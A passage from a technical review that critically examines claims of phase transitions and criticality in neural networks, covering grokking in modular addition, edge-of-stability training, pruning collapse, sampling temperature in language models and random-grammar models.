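The theory of Rubin and colleagues doesn't model delayed generalization. To make the equations solvable, they replace the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. In modular addition they train on all p² sums, which leaves no held-out examples to distinguish generalizing from memorizing. They acknowledge that the approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking", but report that experiments with finite datasets show the same feature learning together with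 a gap between training and test performance. Their result is therefore good evidence for a first-order transition in what hidden units represent, but it can't explain why test accuracy lags behind training accuracy, because the theory includes neither held-out data nor training time.

### The fullest finite-size test

Bi and colleagues trained transformers on part of the data and held out the rest. They used p, the number of hours on the clock (the order of the group, in mathematical terms), as the system size and the training fraction f as the control parameter. Their coarse grid combined 13 primes from 53 to 251 with 10 fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. With 50 seeds per setting, they trained 6,500 networks for addition alone. A denser grid near the transition covered six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

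Their order parameter describes the activity in the layer before the output. They recorded this activity for held-out sums, found the independent directions in which it varied, and compared the five strongest with all the rest:

m = ln(variance along the top five directions / variance along the others)

A Fourier circuit should give a high m, since each frequency needs only two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. But a network that used three frequencies of equal strength would need six directions and could score much lower than one that used two frequencies, even if both added perfectly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a related ambiguity, that the same periodic computation can be concentrated in a few neurons or spread across nearly all of them, depending on the learning rule.

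The results pass several standard tests. The curves of m against f became steeper as p grew. The Binder cumulants crossed near f = 0.39 on the coarse grid and 0.418 on the dense one, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019. The variance between seeds peaked, and the peak grew with p. Bi and colleagues fitted the peak's height with a power law and with a curve that levels off, a constant times 1 − e^(−bp). They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances a fit's errors against its number of adjustable parameters. The power law fit better, by 11.4 AIC points on the coarse grid and 16.8 on the dense one. If each prime contributed one peak, the power law's squared errors were about 2.4 times smaller on the coarse grid and 16 times smaller on the dense one.

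The order of the transition remains unresolved. At the two largest primes, the Binder cumulant had a negative dip, which extrapolates to −0.67 ± 0.11 for infinite p and suggests a first-order transition. However, the coarse grid had given a value near zero, and the histograms of m across seeds had a single peak. A distribution with one peak and a long tail can also produce a negative cumulant, as an exponential distribution does with a value of −1.

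The mixed phase could also reconcile the dip with the single peak. Bi and colleagues looked for two groups of networks, but in Rubin and colleagues' theory every network contains two groups of units, in similar proportions across runs. A histogram across runs would then have one peak even at a first-order transition.

Bi and colleagues could not determine any critical exponents from the data. Their estimates of 1/ν, which measures how quickly the transition sharpens with size, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared. Their attempts at data collapse fitted so well that they suspected overfitting.

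### How far the crossings can be trusted

Bi and colleagues tested only one alternative to a phase transition, a saturating curve that rises fastest at the start and then flattens. A peak that grew slowly at first and levelled off beyond p = 397 would match neither formula. The primes they used span less than a factor of eight.

The variance may also grow because the gap between the low and high values of m widens with p. Bi and colleagues multiplied the variance by the number of seeds, which was always 50, and not by the size of the system, so they tested whether the variance itself grew. Their m is a logarithm with no upper limit, and its curves shift upward as p increases. A widening gap would increase the variance even if the fluctuations stayed the same relative to the gap. Dividing the variance by the square of the gap would remove this effect.

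The Binder cumulant has a similar weakness, because it depends on where m is zero. Symmetry fixes that point for a magnetization, but here m is the logarithm of a ratio, so its zero is arbitrary. Comparing the average variance per direction instead of the total would add 3.2 to every value of m and could move the crossings. Bi and colleagues reply that ratios like the cumulant still cross properly for a positive quantity that follows a single scaling form. But that form requires m to change by a constant factor when the system is rescaled, and a logarithm would more naturally change by a constant amount.

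All the transformers had a width of 128 at every value of p. Every prime on the dense grid is larger than 128, so the hints of a first-order transition come only from networks with more possible answers than internal dimensions. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck could shift from the task to the network's capacity if p went far beyond their range, but they take the orderly crossings as a sign that this has not happened yet. Repeating the dense grid at widths of 256 and 512 would test this.

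The two grids also give different boundaries, partly because the coarse grid has no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so its estimate depends on interpolation. An earlier analysis of the coarse sweep put the boundary at 0.411 instead of 0.390. Multiplication gives another rough idea of the uncertainty. Once relabelled, the nonzero numbers modulo p multiply exactly as the numbers modulo p − 1 add, so the two tasks should have nearly the same boundary. The coarse sweep gave 0.431 for multiplication, 0.02 higher than the comparable figure for addition. Bi and colleagues found no significant drift within either grid, but the grid with larger primes has the higher boundary, so drift could also contribute to the difference between the grids.

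Training time is the most serious problem. Every run stopped by step 40,000, with batches of 512 examples. At f = 0.4, that allows more than 10,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only about 325 for p = 397, so some networks that Bi and colleagues counted as failing to generalize may have needed more training. A boundary at a fixed fraction is surprising in any case, because a few frequencies describe the rule however large the table is, and 40% of the table at p = 397 is about 63,000 sums. One would expect the necessary fraction to fall as p grows, unless something else, such as the step limit, keeps it high.

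Bi and colleagues have shown that, for one transformer and one training budget, the boundary sharpens as the task gets larger, which a single steep curve could not show. Their evidence that the sharpening would continue without limit is weaker, and they do not claim to have found a critical point.

### Avalanches of gradients

Two papers by the physicist Ping Wang, both from April 2026, look for self-organized criticality during grokking. The method comes from a model of earthquakes. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, takes the gradient at one moment in training and places its entries, one for each weight, on the nodes of a random graph. An entry is active if its size is above the 90th percentile. Each active entry gives away 30% of its value in equal shares to its neighbours, which may become active in turn. The total number of these events is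 the size of the avalanche. Comparing networks with different numbers of weights N gives an exponent D:

largest avalanche ∝ N^D

The first paper studied networks with 81 to 2,001 weights learning XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. XOR has only four input patterns, and the networks trained on all of them, so the experiment could not show delayed generalization. Wang presents this as a way of isolating the change in the gradients. The first paper also reported that a companion study of modular addition, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), had found an "identical" signature, but in that study D fell from 1.12 to 0.92. The companion study trained transformers on addition with p = 59 and held out 20% of the sums.

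Wang interprets the two directions as attraction toward a shared critical state at D = 1, but values near 1 have a simpler explanation. The threshold always activates a tenth of the entries, so a network with twice as many weights starts with twice as many active ones. If each then sets off about the same number of further events, the total is proportional to N and D is 1. Wang's control confirms this, since unstructured random gradients also give a D of about 1. Crossing 1 means only that the number of events per weight switches between growing and shrinking as N increases.

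The change is also fairly small. The exponents for modular addition imply that the largest transformer had about 1.4 times as many events per weight as the smallest before grokking, and about 0.8 times as many afterwards. D was already 0.89 ± 0.03 around the time of grokking and did not settle at 1, which it should have done if 1 were an attractor. When Wang compared runs in which the avalanches altered the training gradients with runs in which they did not, D differed by up to 0.14 in modular addition, which is more than its distance from 1 before or after grokking.

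D may still be useful for predicting which runs will generalize. At epoch 100, it was about 1.02 for the group that later grokked and 1.75 for the group that didn't. Test accuracy didn't separate the groups until 100 to 200 epochs later. However, the groups were not matched, because the first contained six chosen widths and the second every available width. Even if D reliably predicted grokking, that would not show that the network was near a critical point.

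### Renormalizing the neurons

The most ambitious claim is that grokking has a full set of critical exponents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that studied the toy model of superposition, derive them by renormalization in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*. In a magnet, renormalization means grouping neighbouring spins into blocks, treating each block as a single spin and calculating the new couplings between blocks. At a critical point, this leaves the couplings unchanged. If each block is b spins long, a small displacement from that point grows by a factor of b^y, and the values of y determine the exponents.

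Chen and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring units on half of the sums for p = 97. All 30 runs reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. They treated the training epoch as the temperature, weight decay as the magnetic field, and the sum of all squared weights as the order parameter. Hidden units have no positions, so the researchers measured how strongly each pair interacted through the loss and placed strongly coupled units close together on a line. They then merged adjacent units in pairs.

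Two numbers summarized the couplings, the average strengths between first and second neighbours. A regression across epochs and weight-decay settings gave a 2 × 2 matrix that maps the old pair of numbers to the new one. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which displacements grow along two special directions, were 1.571 and −1.616. The five exponents derived from them agreed within 1% to 10% with estimates that Chen and colleagues made directly from the training runs.

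The negative eigenvalue is a problem because it moves a displacement from one side of the transition to the other at every step. In a magnet, blocking keeps the system on the same side, so a magnet slightly above its critical temperature looks like one further above it. Chen and colleagues assign the negative eigenvalue to the temperature-like direction, which means that merging units would turn a network that is about to generalize into one that already has. They attribute the sign to their simplified description of the couplings and apply the step twice, which makes the factor positive (2.61) and leaves the exponent unchanged. The sign still suggests that the two numbers don't capture a real change of scale, because a step of size 2 should be equivalent to two equal smaller steps, and the square of a real factor can't be negative.

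Oddly, the matrix's diagonal entries also nearly cancel, so its eigenvalues are almost equal in size and opposite in sign. The two values of y, 0.69 and 0.65, are therefore nearly equal. Replacing both with 0.672, computed from the geometric mean of the eigenvalues' sizes, gives the last column below.

| Exponent | Describes | Direct estimate | From renormalization | From one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
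| α | variance of the loss | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.512 |
| β | order parameter | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| γ | susceptibility | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.512 |
| ν | correlation length | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.488 |
| δ | response to the field | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.048 |

The single number agrees with the direct estimates within 2% to 12%, nearly as well as the original pair. The five matches contain little more information than one. The regression behind them is also fragile, because it has to determine six numbers from 65 points and discounts those away from the centre so steeply that their combined weight equals about 1.6 full points.

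The direct estimates also have problems. The variance of the order parameter peaked at epoch 118, but Chen and colleagues placed the transition at epoch 145, where test accuracy rose fastest. At a continuous transition, the peak should move toward the transition as the system grows, but nobody can check this with only one size. The fits for α, β and γ use three separate ranges of epochs, and within each, the distance from epoch 145 varies by a factor of only about three. Many smooth curves look like power laws over such a short range.

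Chen and colleagues also did not vary the number of units. Merging a trained network's 500 units into 250 blocks doesn't show how a network trained with 250 units would behave. They did vary p when measuring one exponent, ν. Across seven values of p and 350 runs, the relative spread in the time needed to reach 50% test accuracy narrowed roughly as p^(−0.71), close to the predicted p^(−0.69). This is the best evidence in the paper, but it depends on assuming that the same exponent governs both p and the length of the line of units. Ordinary averaging would also narrow the spread, as p^(−0.5) over p independent contributions or as 1/p over p² of them, and the measured power lies between these.

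### Four definitions of the transition

| Study | Size | Control parameter | Order parameter | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | width, inputs and data together | data, noise and width, combined in u | overlap of a hidden unit with the teacher | first-order |
| Bi and colleagues | modulus p | training fraction | concentration of activity in five directions | a transition of unknown order |
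| Wang | number of weights | training time relative to grokking | avalanche exponent D | critical at D = 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | p, for one exponent only | training epoch | sum of squared weights | critical, with five exponents |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a valid measurement. Bi and colleagues reject the number of weights, which Wang uses, as a size variable. They also argue that weight norms mix information about the transition with the effects of the optimizer and weight decay, which would make Chen and colleagues' order parameter invalid. Rubin and colleagues change the width, but they also change the data, noise and weight decay with it by fixed rules, so their networks form a single family.

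The conclusions of Rubin and colleagues and Bi and colleagues are compatible if the transition is first-order with a mixed phase. Rubin and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Chen and colleagues, who study nearly the same network for modular addition. Both could be right, because Rubin and colleagues vary the noise at equilibrium while Chen and colleagues follow a network through training, and a jump in training can be a different event from a Bayesian transition. But if both results describe the same transition, it cannot be both first-order and continuous. The order of the transition may also depend on the task. Bojan Žunkovič and Enej Ilievski have derived critical exponents and distributions of grokking times for solvable models that learn local rules, so at least some models of grokking have critical behaviour.

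An experiment on the squaring network could distinguish between these descriptions. It would vary p, the width and the training fraction, train each network until it stopped changing, and score how closely each hidden unit matched a Fourier wave. The scores should form two groups with a gap that remains as the networks grow if the transition is first-order, or a single group that moves away from zero without a gap if it is continuous.

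### Slow training without a transition

Several explanations of grokking do not require a phase transition. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues propose that a network passes from lazy to rich training. It first memorizes the training examples quickly, while its internal features barely change. The features then change slowly, which delays generalization. This would explain why large starting weights make grokking appear on images, text and molecules, a finding that Chen and colleagues cite. It also fits the run with p = 17, in which the kernel, a measure of how training on one example affects another, changed substantially during grokking.

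Weight decay can determine the speed of the slow process. With the settings of that run, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of 2.72 about every 1,700 steps, so the network passed 90% test accuracy after roughly six such periods. A delay of this kind does not require a threshold. Researchers have reproduced grokking in linear models, which have no hidden features to reorganize.

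Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a second explanation, circuit efficiency, in 2023. The memorizing circuit is quick to learn, but it needs larger weights to produce equally confident answers. The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn, then replaces the memorizing one because weight decay favours smaller weights. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, while the weights needed for the rule stay about the same size, so there should be a dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. If a network that has already grokked trains further on a dataset below that size, it should lose its ability to generalize, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. Their account explains the delay without a transition in time, but the favoured solution still switches from memorizing to generalizing as the dataset grows, much as at a first-order transition, so the account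 conflicts less with that of Rubin and colleagues than it first appears to.

The third explanation, from Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues in 2025, compares grokking to the relaxation of a glass. A glass can take an extremely long time to reach a more stable state, without going through any phase transition. One cause is an entropy barrier, where very few of the available moves lead to improvement. *Glassy Mean-Field Dynamics of the Backgammon model* estimates the waiting time as the number of states available now divided by the number with lower energy, so if one state in a million has lower energy, finding it takes about a million tries. *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* describes a system that slows down in this way without a thermodynamic transition. In a neural network, memorizing solutions may vastly outnumber generalizing ones, in which case training would spend most of its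 time among the memorizing ones.

Bi and colleagues argue that shared crossings and a growing peak fit a phase transition better than a general slowdown, but their limit of 40,000 steps weakens the argument. Networks may take longer to grok when f is smaller, and the relative spread in grokking times may narrow as p grows, as Chen and colleagues measured in their own network. If so, the fraction of runs that generalize within the limit would depend more steeply on f as p increased, even if every run would eventually generalize. The crossings would still need an explanation, because slow training gives no obvious reason for different primes to share a boundary. Extending the runs near f = 0.4 to 400,000 steps would distinguish the two explanations. The boundary would move to smaller fractions if the step limit had set it, but would stay in place if it came from a phase transition in the amount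 of data.

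## Do trained networks sit near a critical point?

Grokking happens during training, but other claims of criticality concern networks trained in the ordinary way. Some researchers argue that training itself brings a network to a critical point. Others argue that a trained network reaches one when they remove its connections or change how it generates text. The evidence is strongest for the edge of stability, a boundary that training reaches without intervention.

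### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. They tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. The sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value.

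A single weight x is enough to explain the number. Suppose the loss is ½ax², so that a is the curvature and the minimum is at zero. The slope at x is ax, and one step of gradient descent gives

x_next = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηa is between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature a to be below 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x changes sign each time but shrinks to 0.5% of its original size in 50 steps. At 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times larger.

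Cohen and colleagues used this learning rate to train a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and its sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to swing along the sharpest direction by growing amounts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have grown forever, but the network's loss resumed falling, though unevenly, and its sharpness stayed near 200. When they cut the learning rate by a third in a similar run, the sharpness immediately started rising toward the new limit of 300. They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional designs and in a transformer trained on text.

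Staying below the limit is possible but slow. Cohen and colleagues calculated that training one standard image network with a learning rate small enough to avoid the edge would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network trained in 329 steps.

Nobody knows why the sharpness rises, but *Self-Stabilization* (Damian et al., 2022) explains how negative feedback stops it. If the weights are a distance x from the bottom of the valley along the sharpest direction, and S is the sharpness, the loss includes a term ½Sx². Gradient descent can lower this term by moving the other weights to where S is smaller, and the pull toward smaller S grows with x². Large swings in x therefore reduce the sharpness until it is below 2/η. The swings then die down, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

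As a side effect, this pull lowers the loss on some groups of examples and can raise it on others, according to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026). The outcome for a group depends on whether moving toward flatter regions also improves the network's predictions for it.

The feedback resembles self-organized criticality, because the network's own dynamics bring it to a threshold and hold it there. But the threshold is not a phase transition, because it exists even for a single weight, and a phase transition comes from many interacting parts. The one-weight example also shows the slow recovery that physicists associate with critical points. At a curvature of 199, the swings take about 100 steps to shrink by a factor of 2.72, and at 199.9 they take about 1,000. Zhu, Wang and colleagues reproduced the main behaviour with one simple function, including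 a final sharpness just below 2/η, in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022).

The effect of width is also evidence against a phase transition. A phase transition becomes more abrupt as the system grows, but Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks. Under one common rule for scaling the weights, the sharpness of an infinitely wide network does not rise at all, so the network would never reach the edge of stability.

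With the small random batches used in practical training, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore use a broader definition. They pause the training of a language model, replace its loss with a quadratic approximation, and simulate further training at different learning rates. They also correct for directions in which the loss has negative curvature, because the approximation diverges along these at any learning rate. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, while real training remained stable at all three.

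They found this pattern at most checkpoints in models with up to 787 million parameters. It disappeared when batches were small enough or the learning rate was low enough, for example after the scheduled reduction late in training. A language model can therefore be at the edge of stability for much of its training but not at the end.

### Self-organized criticality with a tuned learning rate

*PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality* (Gokden, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that certain language models can reason because they are trained at a critical point. PLDR stands for "power law decoder representations". In ordinary attention, the network compares two positions in a text by multiplying a vector from one by a vector from the other. Gokden's design puts a matrix between the two vectors. The network computes this matrix in several steps, including raising numbers to learned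 powers.

Gokden trained ten models of 110 million parameters each, nine on about 8 billion tokens and one on 41 billion. The runs differed in their maximum learning rate and in the number of warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises from zero. Some models wrote grammatical English and others wrote random words. Gokden calls the conditions that produced grammatical English near-critical and most of the other conditions sub-critical.

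The proposed order parameter measures how much the matrix changes between runs that continue the same 100 film reviews, relative to its mean. A value near zero means that the matrix is almost the same whatever the text. The score for reasoning is an average over short multiple-choice tests of common sense and general knowledge. Random guessing would give about 35% on the six tests in the main average. These are the results for the models with 2,000 warm-up steps and 8 billion tokens:

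| Maximum learning rate | Order parameter | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 47 | 35.5% |
| 0.0006 | 18 | 36.3% |
| 0.0008 | 44 | 36.0% |
| 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 41.2% |
| 0.0010 | 184 | 39.2% |
| 0.0012 | 0.02 | 41.0% |

The order parameter separates the working models from the failed ones. But the table has no single boundary between working and failed settings, because the model at 0.0010 failed while the models on either side of it worked. Its loss had spiked during training, as it had at 0.0006 and 0.0008. One model per setting isn't enough to tell whether a failure marks a boundary or happened by chance in an unstable run.

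The scores are also weak evidence of reasoning. GPT-Neo-125M, an ordinary transformer of similar size, scored 41.9%, higher than every PLDR model trained on 8 billion tokens. The main average leaves out two tests on which the failed models did unusually well, but including them does not change which group is ahead.

The word "self-organized" fits badly. In the sandpile model that introduced the idea, grains fall one at a time and the pile steepens until avalanches keep it at a critical slope, whatever its starting shape. Gokden, by contrast, had to search for pairs of learning rate and warm-up that worked, and reports that the right range depends on the data, the tokenizer and the training setup. The two models whose learning rates rose most slowly both failed, and the one whose learning rate rose fastest worked, so warm-up doesn't seem to provide the slow driving that a sandpile also needs.

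The term "critical" is also doubtful. Gokden infers a diverging correlation length from the working models' similar loss curves and nearly constant matrices. But a system near a critical point responds strongly to small influences, and these matrices hardly respond at all.

A flaw in the design could explain the results more simply. A language model has to predict each token from earlier ones, so a mask hides the later ones during training. In Gokden's equations, the matrix comes from a sum over all positions in the text, and the mask applies only afterwards. The matrix could therefore leak information about the tokens the model is supposed to predict. A model that used the leak would reach a very low training loss but write nonsense on its own, because the later tokens wouldn't exist yet. A model with a constant matrix couldn't use the leak, so it would have a higher loss and write normally.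 Gokden reports this combination. Computing the matrix from earlier tokens only would show whether the two "phases" still appear.

Some feedback rules need no search for the right settings. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) used a local rule in which each unit strengthens some of its incoming weights when its output varies little across a batch of images and weakens them when its output varies a lot. Networks with nine hidden layers started with weights from a quarter to twice a reference size, and all converged to a state in which signals neither faded nor grew from layer to layer. Small disturbances also stopped growing or shrinking on average, as at the edge of chaos.

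Part of this result is built into the rule. It compares each unit's activity with the average activity of the input images and pushes every layer toward that average, so output and input activity necessarily end up about equal. A more informative experiment combined the rule with ordinary training on handwritten digits. Without the rule, training moved the network away from the critical point into the chaotic phase, and this network had the highest accuracy. The more strongly Vock and Meisel applied the rule, the closer the network stayed to the critical point and the worse it classified the digits.

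### Removing connections until the network fails

Pruning means deleting a trained network's weights, usually the smallest first, so that it takes less computation to run. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) treat the fraction p of connections that remain as a control parameter. They pruned a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one, each trained on two sets of handwritten characters, MNIST and the harder KMNIST. They removed connections in 5,000 equal steps and retrained the network after each step.

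The networks lost little accuracy until about 98% of their connections were gone. The fully connected network, which started at 97% accuracy on MNIST and 86% on KMNIST, collapsed with less than 1% of its connections left on MNIST and about 1.2% on KMNIST. Pesce and colleagues describe the collapse with two power laws:

accuracy ∝ (p − pc)^μ

prediction entropy ∝ (p − pc)^θ

The critical fraction is pc, and prediction entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its answers over the ten classes. They report that the exponents for the two measures, μ and θ, are qualitatively consistent with each other, and they take this as a sign of a common universality class. In one of the four cases, the fully connected network on KMNIST, the fluctuations were too large for a reliable estimate.

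The comparison is to percolation, the study of when a network that loses links breaks into disconnected pieces. In a large random network, a cluster that spans much of the system appears once each node has more than one link on average, and its share of the nodes grows continuously from zero as that average rises. The share follows the same equation as the chance that a neuronal avalanche never stops. A pruned network needs unbroken paths from input to output, so a percolation transition is plausible.

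The power laws don't establish a critical point. Any network must fail when it loses enough connections, and a critical point would make that failure sharper in larger networks. Pesce and colleagues can't test this because they use only one network of each type. If the collapse depends on the number of links per unit, as in percolation, doubling the width should roughly halve pc, which would be easy to check. The formula for accuracy also has a problem at pc, where it goes to zero even though a network that guesses among ten balanced classes is right 10% of the time. Subtracting that 10% would change the exponent.

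They also found that the surviving weights changed most near the collapse. This looks like a peak in susceptibility, but one would expect larger changes toward the end even without a transition, because each step removes a larger share of the remaining connections. A step removes 0.02% of the original connections, which is 2% of what remains when the network is down to 1%, and 20% when it is down to 0.1%.

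Pesce and colleagues also shuffled the connections that survived pruning while keeping the number at each unit the same. The shuffled networks could still learn, though less well than the original, but networks with the same number of connections chosen entirely at random could not be trained. A pruned network's ability to learn therefore seems to depend partly on how many connections each unit keeps, which is a finding more about structure than about criticality.

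### Sampling temperature

The most direct analogy with a magnet comes from the way language models choose words. A model gives every possible next token a score z, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z′/T) over all tokens)

T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. Low temperatures tend to produce text that repeats itself, and high temperatures produce gibberish.

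Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, argue that a continuous transition separates the two. They generated texts with the openly available Pythia models, mostly the version with 160 million parameters. They then replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicted another later in the text.

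At T = 0.4, this correlation levelled off at a positive value, as in an ordered phase. At T = 1.6, it fell quickly toward zero. At T = 1, it fell very slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.2, so a hundredfold increase in distance reduced it by a factor of 2.5.

They then added up the correlations over texts of different lengths N. The result, τ, equals N times the variance of the share of proper nouns, the same formula as for the susceptibility of a magnet. τ kept growing with N at temperatures below about 1 and levelled off above it, which they take as proof of a phase transition. The behaviour was similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages. It first appeared after about 100 of the 143,000 training steps.

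Varying the length of the text is a real finite-size test, and few studies of language models attempt one. But τ also grows when texts differ from one another in a lasting way. If each text kept its own fixed share of proper nouns, however long it ran, τ would grow in exact proportion to N. A model stuck in a loop produces such lasting differences, but so would a model that wrote one text about football and another about algebra. Pooling such texts is similar to pooling neuronal avalanches from different levels of arousal.

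Pythia also cannot undergo a true phase transition at any temperature above zero, because its context window is fixed. It chooses each token using a limited number of earlier ones, and every token has some chance of coming next, so the text can always leave a loop. Correlations must therefore eventually decay exponentially, even if that takes far longer than any text in the experiment. A true transition would require the context window to grow with the text. The change in Pythia is strictly a crossover, though it may look just like a transition over 1,000 words.

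Nakaishi and colleagues go further and conclude that natural language itself is critical, because the model predicts real text best at T = 1, close to the critical temperature. But training adjusts the model to predict real text as well as possible at T = 1, so the best temperature had to be about 1. This does not explain why the transition is also near 1, and studies disagree about where the transition is. Sebastián Bahamondes reported it at about 0.1 in GPT-2, an older model, and another group reports 1.2.

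### Token vectors as spins

The figure of 1.2 comes from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025). The O(N) model describes a magnet whose spins are arrows with N components instead of up or down. Sun and Haghighat treat each token's vector as a spin and define the energy of a text from the products of all pairs of these vectors. They generated texts of 1,024 tokens with six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all six, the energy rose with temperature until the temperature reached about 1.2, then stopped rising.

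Below that temperature, they fitted the energy with a power law whose exponent α describes the specific heat, the rate at which energy rises with temperature. A formula for O(N) models in more than four dimensions then converts the exponent into a number of dimensions d:

d = 2(2 − α)/(1 − α)

The fitted exponents range from 0.49 to 0.62, which gives 5.9 to 7.3 dimensions, with higher values for larger models. Sun and Haghighat read this as a measure of the model's internal complexity and conjecture that generated text is in the same universality class as the O(N) magnet.

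The formula converts any α below 1 into some number of dimensions, so the fit does not test that conjecture. A test would require measuring a second exponent independently and checking whether it gives the same d. A separate estimate of the texts' dimension gave values between 5.2 and 6.2, which Sun and Haghighat regard as the same order of magnitude as the d from the fit. The physics also differs from a magnet's, because a language model samples one token at a time and never uses the energy defined here.

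They report a second transition as model size increases. Above the critical temperature, energy fell again in the three smaller models but not in the three larger ones, which have at least 7 billion parameters. Six models are too few to distinguish a transition from a gradual change.

### Power laws from trees

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, show that a power law at T = 1 isn't hard to produce without a critical point, which makes it weaker evidence of one. They built artificial languages in which one symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and so on for ten generations, giving texts of 1,024 tokens. Because they knew the rules, they could calculate the exact probability of every next token and then apply the softmax temperature, without training a network.

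They measured how much one token reveals about another as a function of the distance between them. At every temperature they tried, this quantity fell as a power law, with an exponent that rose smoothly with temperature. They saw neither the plateau of an ordered phase nor the exponential decay of a disordered one.

The geometry of a tree explains this. Suppose that each link between a parent and a child multiplies the correlation by k, a number below 1. Two tokens at a distance r are connected through a common ancestor, and the path between them has about 2 log₂ r links. Their correlation is therefore about

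k^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ k)

which is a power law in r for any k. Doubling the distance adds only two links. With k = 0.93, the exponent is about −0.2, the same as Nakaishi and colleagues found in Pythia's texts, and nothing has been tuned to a critical point.

A smoothly changing exponent can even imitate the threshold in τ. If correlations fall as r^(−η), their sum grows with the length of the text when η is below 1 and levels off when η is above 1. τ would then appear to diverge below the temperature where η crosses 1, although the correlations have the same form on both sides of it.

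Kühn and Rosenow leave open the possibility of a transition in real language models. Their languages have 16 symbols and a rigid tree, and at high temperatures the correlations fell to the level of statistical noise so quickly that as few as three points were left for a fit. These languages also do not reproduce the plateau that Nakaishi and colleagues saw at T = 0.4. The power law at T = 1 is poor evidence for criticality, but the onset of repetition at low temperatures still needs an explanation. Lengthening the texts and the context window together would show whether that onset becomes sharper.

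### The dispute over random grammars

Similar questions arose earlier about the random language model, a simpler model that the physicist Eric DeGiuli proposed in 2019. In it, a grammar's rules have random probabilities. DeGiuli argued that as the probabilities become more unequal, the sentences pass through a phase transition from noise to structure. Nakaishi and Hukushima, who later argued for a transition in Pythia, found no sharp transition in DeGiuli's model for any finite vocabulary.

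DeGiuli's grammars are context-free, meaning that a symbol's neighbours don't affect what it turns into. One group has since studied grammars in which they do. Its first model had a transition, but it also had direct interactions between distant symbols, which are known to cause transitions in ordinary magnets. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) removed those interactions in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*. In their model, a symbol either splits into two copies of itself or changes to another symbol with a probability that depends on its two immediate neighbours. A temperature controls how strongly neighbours tend to match.

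With 20 distinct symbols and sentences 16 to 4,096 symbols long, the order parameter and the susceptibility changed more sharply at a temperature of about 0.24 the longer the sentences were. Correlations decayed as a power law at every temperature below this point and quickly above it. Toji and colleagues identify this as a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which the whole low-temperature phase is critical instead of a single point.

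A chain of symbols with only short-range interactions should have no transition at equilibrium. Toji and colleagues suggest that the growth of the sentence connects distant symbols, because they may once have been neighbours. This is close to the tree argument, since splitting gives distant symbols a common ancestor. The same doubt applies, because a power law that gradually steepens could look like rapid decay above 0.24.

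The type of transition is less certain than its existence. Toji and colleagues collapsed their susceptibility curves using ordinary power-law scaling, with ν = 2.5 and γ = 2.0. At a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, the correlation length grows faster than any power, so no finite ν should describe it. The Binder cumulant also became negative near the transition, which can indicate a first-order transition.

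Toji and colleagues' results support the claim that growth by splitting can create long-range order without long-range interactions, but not their broader conclusion that the transition comes from the intrinsic nature of language. The transition disappeared when symbols became final more often than they split, which kept sentences short. The temperature in their model governs how symbols adapt to their neighbours inside a grammar, so a transition there does not imply one in the sampling temperature of a trained language model.

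## Abrupt gains in language models

Language models show two kinds of abrupt gain. In the first, an ability appears suddenly during a single training run, and performance is plotted against the training step. In the second, trained models up to some size fail a task and larger ones succeed, and performance is plotted against the number of weights. Each point on the second plot is the end of a separate run, and each size is usually trained with only one seed.

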